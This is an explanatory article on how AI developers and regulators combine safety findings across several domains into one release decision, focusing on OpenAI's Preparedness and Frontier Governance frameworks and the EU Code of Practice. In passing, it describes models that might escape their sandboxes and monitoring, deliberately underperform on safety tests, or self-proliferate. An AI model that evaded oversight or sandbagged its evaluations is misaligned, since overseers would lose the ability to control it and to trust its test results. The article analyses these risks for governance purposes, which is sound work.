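# Should an AI system be held back when it fails in one safety domain?

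## What does it mean to let the weakest safety domain decide a release?

A general-purpose AI model can do many unrelated kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software, explaining virology papers and operating a computer on someone's behalf. Each ability can lead to serious harm in a different way, and a safeguard against one harm may do nothing to prevent another. Companies that build the most capable models therefore test each new one for several dangers before they release it. A *safety domain* is one such danger, with its own tests and verdict.

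OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets new AI laws in California and the European Union. It covers four domains: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

A model's safety results can differ between domains. It may be well guarded against misuse in biology but poorly guarded against misuse in hacking, and the developer still has to decide what to do with the model. The developer can base the decision on the worst result, combine the results into an overall judgement, or release the model with the weak domain closed off.

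### How a developer judges one domain

The developer starts with a threat model, a description of how the harm would come about, including who does what and where the AI helps. The developer uses it to set a *capability threshold*, the level of ability in a domain at which its policy requires extra protection. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds in each domain it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it can, for example, automate entire attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help.

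Testers then try to find the most dangerous things the model can do. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to create the same conditions. The company still treats the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model.

A model needs *safeguards* in a domain only if it crosses the threshold there. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring use, and limiting who has access. OpenAI's staff write a report that lists the safeguards against each route to harm and estimates the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains in the domain with the safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal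 panel then reviews this report alongside the capability results and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

The remaining step is to compare the residual risk with an acceptable limit, which AI developers define less precisely than older industries do. In their literature review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of such figures. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves much to the judgment of the people applying the test. That wording may change, since the company was rewriting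 the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### What makes a domain weak

In a release decision, a safety domain is weak if its residual risk is high, usually because the model is very good at something dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the ordinary meaning, in which a program that is weak at chess plays it badly.

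OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra therefore has a great deal of hacking ability and needs unusually strong safeguards in that domain. Whether cybersecurity counts as a weak domain for Astra depends on how much risk those safeguards leave. A model that knows too little biology to help anyone make a pathogen can pass in that domain even with flimsy safeguards, because it has little dangerous ability for them to contain.

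General ability is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of what models are inclined to do when they could do harm, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on a popular measure of overall quality. Some of the most capable models were among the most inclined to act dangerously, while others about as capable were much less inclined to. Models consistently did worse in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading or extending itself) than in other domains. These models are now old, and the exact figures matter less than the lack of a link between ability and safety.

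OpenAI's framework states that reducing a model's risk generally does not require reducing its capability, since a developer can add a filter or limit access instead.

A domain passes if *r*/*L* is no greater than 1, where *r* is the residual risk in that domain and *L* is the acceptable limit. The *weakest domain* is the one with the highest residual risk relative to its limit (the largest *r*/*L*), even if every domain passes.

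This need not be the domain with the largest risk. Suppose a model has a 2-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a major cyberattack, against a limit of 5 in 1,000, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a biological attack, against a limit of 1 in 20,000. The ratios are 0.4 and 2. Biology is the weakest domain, even though the cyberattack is twenty times likelier, because society tolerates far less of the biological risk. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has real ones this precise, which is part of the difficulty.)

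### Three release rules and one scorecard

A hypothetical model crosses the capability threshold in four domains, so each needs protection. Testers make 100 attempts at harm in each domain and count how many the safeguards stop.

| Safety domain | Safeguard score | Attempts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 98 | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 97 | 3 |
| Unauthorised action by the model | 96 | 4 |
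| Cyberattack | 61 | 39 |
| Average | 88 | 12 |

Under the *weakest-domain rule*, the developer releases the model only if every domain passes its own limit. With a bar of 80 in each domain, the cyber score of 61 blocks the release, and raising the 98 to 100 would not change that. The developer has to improve the cyber safeguards, which is arguably where it ought to be working anyway. OpenAI took a similar approach in its 2023 framework, committing not to release a model above a "Medium" risk level until safeguards brought its score back down. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the same idea within a single kind of hazard. Assessors who have several scenarios for that hazard record the highest risk among them, so that milder scenarios do not dilute it.

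Under the *aggregate rule*, the developer releases the model if a combined measure of all the domains passes. The measure may be an average score, a sum of risks, or a committee's overall judgement. If the bar is an average of 85, the imaginary model passes with 88. It would still pass if its cyber score fell as low as 49, with more than half of all attempted cyberattacks getting through.

A developer can respond to this objection by choosing a better average, such as one that weights the domains. If cyber gets a weight *w* and the other three domains, whose mean is 97, split the remainder equally, the combined score is 97 − 36*w*, which falls below 85 once *w* exceeds one third. With the same test results, the model passes if cyber counts for a quarter of the total and fails if it counts for two fifths, so the decision now depends on whoever picks the weights.

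Another option is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the root, so a low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes one for judging whether an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) is ready for use. On the imaginary scorecard, the geometric mean is 86.4. Because of the 61, this is a point and a half below the ordinary average, but the model still passes. However, the paper combines the mean with a cap that holds the final score below the passing mark, whatever the mean, if the agent breaks certain release-blocking conditions or if evidence is missing in a required dimension.

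*AURA* (2025), a scheme for scoring the risk of an agent's actions, takes a less strict approach. It adds up weighted risks and then calculates how unevenly they are spread, so an assessor can see when a low average hides one or two high risks.

Real models can have safety scores this uneven. According to *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 complied with 44% of harmful requests on average, but the rate was 8% for requests about human trafficking and 93% for requests about surveillance. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found an average safety score of 73.2% across ten domains, yet twelve of the twenty models scored 100% in at least one domain. These studies show that an average can poorly describe every domain it covers, but they mostly concern everyday misuse and not mass-casualty weapons, so they cannot show that scores are as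 uneven in the most dangerous domains.

One argument for combining results is that someone who lives alongside an AI system bears the total risk from it, whichever domain the harm comes from. Suppose a second imaginary model scores 81 in all four domains. It passes the weakest-domain rule, which requires 80 in every domain, but its average of 81 fails the aggregate rule. It also lets through 76 attempts in 400, while the lopsided model lets through 48. Neither rule is always stricter than the other. Established risk management also allows trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues cite a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if the developer has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere.

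Whether such a trade makes sense depends on what the scores measure. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates three questions that anyone using a total should answer: whether its components share a scale, whether the trade-offs it permits are acceptable, and whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it. The scores in the imaginary scorecard don't share a scale, because two successful attempts at a biological weapon could easily do more damage than 39 successful intrusions into company networks. The domain that scored 98 might therefore have a higher residual risk than the one that scored 61. The weakest-domain rule has a similar problem, because someone has to set a limit for each domain, and a uniform bar of 80 is almost certainly wrong for some of them. But the rule doesn't require anyone to decide how many network intrusions equal one epidemic.

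Under *tiered release*, the developer restricts functions or users according to the risk in each domain, rather than withholding or releasing the whole model. The public could get the imaginary model's writing, coding and research help, while only vetted security firms get its advanced cyber functions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an early version, which ran from no extra restrictions, for a model with no severe risks, to no deployment, for a model with severe risks that nobody could confidently mitigate. Between these was a category for models with "some severe risks discovered, but some safe use-cases", which would be subject to identity checks on customers, limits on retraining the model, and bans on certain applications. The paper's example was an assistant that can help generate new vaccines but can also, without significant safeguards,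 predict which pathogens would escape the immunity that vaccines give. This case is hard because the helpful and harmful functions seem to draw on much the same knowledge.

Tiered release can satisfy the weakest-domain rule, because an access limit is itself a safeguard. Under OpenAI's framework, trustworthy users can be one reason to judge a risk small enough. If the developer closes the cyber functions to the public and tests again, the restricted system may stay within the limit for the cyber domain, and then every domain passes. The two approaches conflict only if people can get around the restriction, or if the developer cannot separate the weak domain from the rest.

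Any of these rules can produce a *false block*, which holds back a system that is in fact acceptable in every domain, or a *false release*, which lets out a system that is unacceptable in at least one. A stricter bar generally reduces false releases but increases false blocks. This definition of a false release favours judging domain by domain, so a defender of the aggregate rule could fairly object to it.

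### Release happens in steps

Developers usually release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, in which staff train and test the model inside sealed computing environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During external deployment, a developer may first give access to a few vetted partners, then offer the model to the paying public, and perhaps finally publish its weights, the files that anyone can download and run.

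A weak domain can matter at one of these steps and not at another. Thirty-nine successful cyberattacks in 100 attempts may be tolerable if only security firms under contract are attempting them. With open weights, the same score would be alarming, because the developer can no longer monitor use, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. A weak domain can also matter when a model stays inside the company. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model with Critical abilities while it is still in development, even if the company does not plan to release it. Outsiders also know far less about how developers decide on internal use, as Ziosi and colleagues note, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

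### The question nobody has settled

The AI industry has not chosen among these rules. In their review, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks tend to set out decisions for one risk at a time. The frameworks often omit or leave implicit how to combine those decisions into a verdict on the whole model, and what criteria to use. The review describes it as unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the model's overall risk unacceptably high.

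Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company will not deploy a model without further mitigation if its residual risks exceed acceptable levels. This could mean a limit on each risk, which would be the weakest-domain rule, or a limit on all the risks taken together. The surrounding text supports the first reading, since it has the company review the risk tiers for each category, but it does not state that reading explicitly.

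Ziosi and colleagues don't answer this question because they set out to map open problems, but they explain why the usual tools of risk management transfer badly. The harms differ in kind: money lost to hackers, deaths from a pathogen, slow erosion of public trust, and violations of rights. Some are far easier to measure than others, and combining them into a single figure loses information.

The risks also interact, which makes it hard to judge each domain alone. OpenAI's framework gives an example under cybersecurity. A model that hacks well and can act for long periods without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it, and the company could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. The scores of 98, 97 and 96 on the imaginary scorecard all depend on the monitoring working. If the model can switch it off, those three scores are too high.

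## Which rule do AI developers' own safety policies follow?

AI developers publish their release rules in documents usually called safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues found that these tend to set out decisions for one risk at a time, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does. Its written rule is a weakest-domain rule, because a dangerous result in one domain is enough to hold up a model, no matter how well it does in the others. But OpenAI chooses which domains count, may loosen its safeguards if a competitor is careless, and leaves the final decision to its chief executive. Any of these can change the outcome as much as the rule does.

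OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In the second, OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed its own criteria for choosing domains, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### The 2023 version: one category was enough

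OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of danger: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or carry out AI research without people. Staff rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower.

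These commitments applied when any category rose, "rather than only when they all increase together". OpenAI's main reason was that abilities in different domains may not improve at the same rate, so it was safer to respond to each one separately. OpenAI also reasoned that specialists could design tests for their own field, and that staff who knew which category had failed could fix it without resorting to "broader, more disruptive actions".

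Under this rule, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium in all four categories but not one rated Low in three and High in the fourth, even though the second model has a lower average risk rating (1.5 rather than 2, if Low counts as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3). The rule also treated four Mediums the same as one Medium, although a model with four presumably carries more total risk.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a newly trained model is rated High for persuasion before safeguards are applied. That rating alone blocks deployment until safeguards lower it to Medium, and OpenAI must also secure the model against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups. OpenAI deploys the model after an outside audit confirms the lower rating, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

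In the second case, staff discover a better prompting method and forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI then stops training until it has safeguards that would keep the rating at High or below. A forecast in one domain could therefore stop work before the model reached Critical.

Even under this early version, a model that failed in one category could still be released to some customers. OpenAI noted that limiting deployment to trusted parties might be enough to lower the model's rating from High to Medium.

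### The 2025 version: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk

In the second version, OpenAI kept the High and Critical thresholds but dropped the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

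Without a Medium rating to aim for, OpenAI now defines passing as having safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm associated with each threshold the model has crossed. It used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, but now calls that a "flawed approach". There is a good case for that view, because such a test can show whether the model refuses dangerous requests but can't measure protection outside the model, such as identity checks or a team that closes suspicious accounts.

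The new standard is harder for outsiders to check. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing risk means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the safeguards sections generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

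The framework supports both views. It gives many examples of useful evidence, such as how quickly staff fix a newly discovered way around the safeguards, or how many accounts a test team can open without detection. But it does not set a pass mark for either measure. Staff choose a pass mark for each safeguard when they prepare a deployment, so the pass marks can change without a change to the policy.

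Within a domain, staff start by listing the plausible ways in which someone could use the model to cause severe harm. For each of these routes, OpenAI must be able to make at least one of three claims:

- Robustness: malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model.
- Usage monitoring: OpenAI would stop or catch them before the harm reached an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who have access will not use the model in that way.

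A separate list covers harm the model might cause by itself. For example, OpenAI could argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, reliably follows instructions, or lacks the permissions it would need.

Put together, the test for misuse is:

release only if, *for every* domain over its threshold and *for every* known route to harm in that domain, *at least one* safeguard claim holds.

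This applies the weakest-domain idea again within each domain. Suppose a filter catches every typed request for help with a pathogen but misses the same request inside an uploaded laboratory file. However well the filter handles typed requests, the domain fails unless monitoring or access limits cover the file-upload route. Within any one route, though, a single good safeguard can make up for several poor ones. The test covers only routes that somebody has thought of.

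OpenAI is more willing to combine evidence when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Every covered model takes a set of automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance. The company may follow these with slower studies, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials. It then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Staff can therefore give little weight to an alarming result on one test if they have good reason to think the test was faulty. This seems reasonable when several tests measure the same ability, but it means the strict part of the rule applies only if the company judges that the model has reached the threshold.

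### What happens when one domain fails

The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on the domain. When a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI's guidelines call for security against theft of the model and for safeguards against misuse before external release. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, they also call for safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company, because a model skilled at hacking might escape its containment.

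For AI self-improvement, the third domain, the guidelines at High list only security controls. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's general rule still requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys any High model, but the guidelines for this domain list none that would apply to customers. Reaching High in this domain is therefore unlikely to delay a commercial release.

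The guidelines for the Critical level are the same in all three domains. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version contains no such standard, so as written it would require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reached Critical in any one domain. OpenAI can end the halt itself by writing the standard, but it must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

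Short of that, a failure usually leads to repairs or a narrower release. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the evidence, can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better safeguards or different deployment conditions. Permanent refusal is not among its options, and the group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This suits the weakest-domain rule because a developer that knows which domain failed can often leave the rest of the product alone.

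### Who decides, and what they may weigh

The Safety Advisory Group only advises. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The 2023 version divided the work in much the same way, except that the full board was responsible for both reviewing and reversing decisions.

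The rule therefore constrains the advice more than the decision. When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the model's capability, the harm that could follow, how effective the safeguards are, and the risk that other companies' models already create. This list doesn't include the model's benefits, so the group has no stated basis for arguing that a model's value to medicine makes up for weak protection against hacking.

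Leadership has no such list. A chief executive who released a model because its benefits seemed to outweigh an insufficiently minimized risk would break OpenAI's promise not to deploy until safeguards are sufficient. But the chief executive could release the same model within the policy by disagreeing with the group about what was sufficient, and the two decisions might look identical from outside.

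Publication and outside review offer some protection against this. OpenAI has committed to publishing its test results and its reasons for each major deployment, and employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. But the commitment to outside review became more conditional between versions. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals set by the advisory group or when leadership or the board asked. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI works with outside testers if it decides that a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available.

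### When a competitor releases first

The second version also lets OpenAI take account of its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself is narrower. It applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

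- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The clause lets OpenAI loosen the limit only within the affected domain, so it does not turn the policy into an aggregate rule. If a competitor releases a poorly guarded hacking model, OpenAI may relax its cyber safeguards, but that release does not allow it to relax its biology safeguards.

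OpenAI's argument is based on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from an unguarded model elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI may send them there while inconveniencing honest users. The safeguards then prevent little harm and may cause some, because defenders lose a useful tool.

The trouble is that an increase looks small beside a large existing risk. Suppose a competitor's release creates a 10-in-1,000 chance of a major cyberattack each year. OpenAI's own model would add 0.1 in 1,000 with full safeguards and 0.5 with looser ones. The looser choice brings the total to 10.5 instead of 10.1, a difference of about 4%, which OpenAI might reasonably describe as not meaningful. Without the competitor, the same choice would multiply the risk by five. The looser safeguards add 0.4 in 1,000 either way. (These numbers are invented.)

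If ten developers each reasoned like this and added 0.5 in 1,000, together they would add 5 in 1,000, half as much as the careless release that began the process. OpenAI included the third condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and it stops a developer from being less careful than its least careful competitor, but it still allows every developer to be only slightly more careful than that competitor. The first condition would have to prevent this, and it depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully".

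Competitors can also affect ordinary decisions, because existing risk from their models is one of the four factors the Safety Advisory Group considers. The framework applies the three conditions only when OpenAI formally adjusts its required safeguards, so in a close case the group could give some weight to a competitor's release without OpenAI having to announce anything.

### Choosing the domains is part of the rule

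A weakest-domain rule can block a model only for failing in a domain on the policy's list. In 2025, OpenAI adopted five criteria for its Tracked Categories, the domains with thresholds that can stop a release. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm, and staff must be able to measure that capability. The harm must also meet OpenAI's definition of severe, be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.

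OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria and removed it. Under the 2023 version, a model whose content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" would have been rated High, and that rating alone would have blocked its release until safeguards lowered it. Recent OpenAI models had already reached Medium, one level below, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). After April 2025, no persuasion result could block a model under the framework.

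OpenAI argued that persuasion falls outside its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook". He pointed to OpenAI's old definition of Critical, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

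His objection is strong for that extreme case and weaker for the levels below it. A model that could talk almost anyone into anything could obtain secrets or passwords from people who control dangerous systems, and the resulting harm could easily be severe by OpenAI's definition. But a model that writes opinion columns about as well as people do would probably have gradual, hard-to-trace effects, which fit the fifth criterion poorly. OpenAI could have kept a threshold for the extreme case and dropped the lower ones.

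OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, for a different reason, to its Research Categories, which it investigates but for which it sets no High or Critical threshold. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the danger by itself. If a model did show dangerous ability there, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. An awkward effect of the measurability criterion is that a danger can drop out of the automatic rule when it is hard to test, however bad it would be.

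OpenAI also split the old autonomy category. Self-improvement stayed on the main list, while the ability to survive and copy itself without permission became a Research Category. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could profitably survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction would have been rated Critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further without safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI would respond to such an ability by making it a Tracked Category, and would then still need to set thresholds.

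Some Research Categories can make it harder for a model to pass in other domains, though they cannot fail a model by themselves. For instance, if a model rated High in cybersecurity can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that those safeguards are adequate despite that ability. If a model deliberately underperforms on safety tests, staff must work around this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its true ability.

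OpenAI also changed its thresholds for Critical risk, lowering the one for cybersecurity and raising the one for self-improvement. In 2023, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The 2025 version relaxed the first condition to flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". For self-improvement, the 2023 threshold was fully autonomous AI research, such as finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

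### Manipulation returns in the legal framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal-compliance document that brought persuasion back under the name of harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are at least 20 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for losses.

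OpenAI now lists manipulation as a risk domain but still has no threshold for it. It sets three tiers of risk for each of the other domains, although it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of harm in those domains, but is still developing a way to do so for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing the model beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which depend on what many accounts do over time. But under this approach, it is hard to see how a model could fail in the manipulation domain before release.

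In the other domains, the legal framework tends towards caution when evidence is missing. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This makes false releases less likely but false blocks, or at least unnecessary safeguards, more likely.

| Policy | Domains with thresholds | What one failure triggers | May benefits or rivals count? | Who decides |
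|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | No deployment above Medium and no further development above High, after safeguards | No provision for either | Leadership; the board can overrule |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before deployment; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies a standard | Benefits are not a listed factor; rivals' releases may count | Leadership; the board can reverse |
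| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control (manipulation has no tiers) | No deployment above acceptable risk without further mitigation | No provision for either | Refers to the 2025 framework; the board of OpenAI's Irish company oversees EU risks |

### A Critical model arrived before the new version

In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before it had one. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, prompted by models that were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated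 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity before it had updated the framework, and its announcement linked to the April 2025 update.

The replacement still seemed unfinished that autumn. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It wanted to require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration.

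None of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 is a new version of the framework. OpenAI was still using the Critical level on 5 November, when it gave that rating to a specialist hacking model and released the model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI had already changed some of its working rules. According to its August post, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates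 that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

These rules depart somewhat from the domain-by-domain approach. A model's general capability triggers monitoring, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold in biology or cybersecurity. A finding in one domain also changed how OpenAI handled a whole model. Once the company decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including work unrelated to hacking.

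## How do regulators combine separate safety findings into one decision?

OpenAI wrote its own release rule and can change it. Regulators could take that freedom away, but so far only the European Union has come close. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company may release an advanced AI model only if its serious risks are acceptable both individually and together. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. These laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none currently includes a safety test that a model must pass.

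Car testers, aviation authorities and drug regulators have had to combine separate safety findings for decades, and they have settled on different answers.

### How the EU Code judges each risk

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet compulsory duties in the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with release decisions, covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

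The chapter is organised around "systemic risks", which correspond closely to safety domains. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, starting from five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and fundamental rights. A signatory can't remove any of the four, so it could not drop manipulation the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own policy in 2025.

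Before putting a model on the market, the company works through four steps for each risk:

1. It writes scenarios for how the harm could come about.
2. It gathers outside information, tests the model, and works out the likely routes to harm.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical".
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework.

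Commitment 4 of the chapter governs the last step. Its Measure 4.1 contains the test, and its Measure 4.2 covers what the company must do with the result.

The main tool in Measure 4.1 is the *risk tier*, a level that the company defines mostly by what a model can do. Tiers resemble the capability thresholds in developers' own policies. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The company must also outline the protections each tier would require and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. These requirements make a company less likely to be left without a plan, as OpenAI was with Astra.

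If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use another criterion, unless the risk is one of the four on the fixed list. Manipulation is one of those four, so it needs measurable tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has none for manipulation, which seems to conflict with the wording of Measure 4.1.

The company must also build in a *safety margin* in case the model becomes more capable after the tests, the tests missed some of what it can already do, or people find ways around the safeguards.

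The chapter gives no formula for the margin, but one simple method would be to multiply *r*/*L*, the ratio of residual risk to limit, by a number *m* that is above 1 and grows with the uncertainty. The domain passes only if the result is at most 1. Suppose the company estimates a risk of 4 in 1,000 against a limit of 5 in 1,000. Without a margin, the domain would pass because the ratio is 0.8. If the true risk could easily be 50% higher than the estimate, *m* is 1.5, so the result is 1.2 and the domain fails.

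A system can therefore fail in a domain because the company knows too little about it, even if no test has shown an unacceptable risk. This gives companies a reason to pay for better tests, since less uncertainty justifies a smaller safety margin.

### One failed risk is enough to stop a release

Measure 4.1 requires the company to determine whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. Measure 4.2 lets it proceed only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable under Measure 4.1.

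Measure 4.2 is most naturally read to mean that one unacceptable risk stops the release, however well the model does elsewhere. It refers back to a decision made risk by risk, and the company has to justify how its criteria ensure that each risk is acceptable. Measure 4.2 doesn't repeat the word "each", so a company's lawyers could perhaps argue for a different reading.

In short, the test is:

release only if *every* risk is acceptable, with its safety margin, *and* the overall risk is acceptable.

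This rule combines a weakest-domain rule with an aggregate rule, so it is at least as strict as either alone. Neither of the two imaginary models compared earlier would pass it, because the lopsided one passed only the aggregate rule and the even one passed only the weakest-domain rule.

Checking the total risk also makes sense, because someone who could accept any one of several risks might reasonably refuse all of them together. In an invented example, a company accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of disaster in each of four domains. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is up to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. One risk can also set off another, which the chapter lists among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic.

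However, the overall test is much less developed than the test for each risk. The company has to describe how it will judge the total risk, but the chapter gives no method for adding the risk of a biological attack to the risk of a manipulated election. A company might argue that the total risk is acceptable because each risk is acceptable. If the regulator accepts this, the overall test adds no requirement beyond the separate tests, and the Code becomes an ordinary weakest-domain rule.

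The company also sets its own limits. The chapter requires "appropriate" tiers and margins, and its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. This definition gives a regulator grounds to challenge a lax limit, but no specific figure to enforce.

### What a company must do after a failure

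Failing the test does not have to end the project. Measure 4.2 requires the company to take three kinds of action before it proceeds:

- hold the model back, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
- add safeguards or better security;
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

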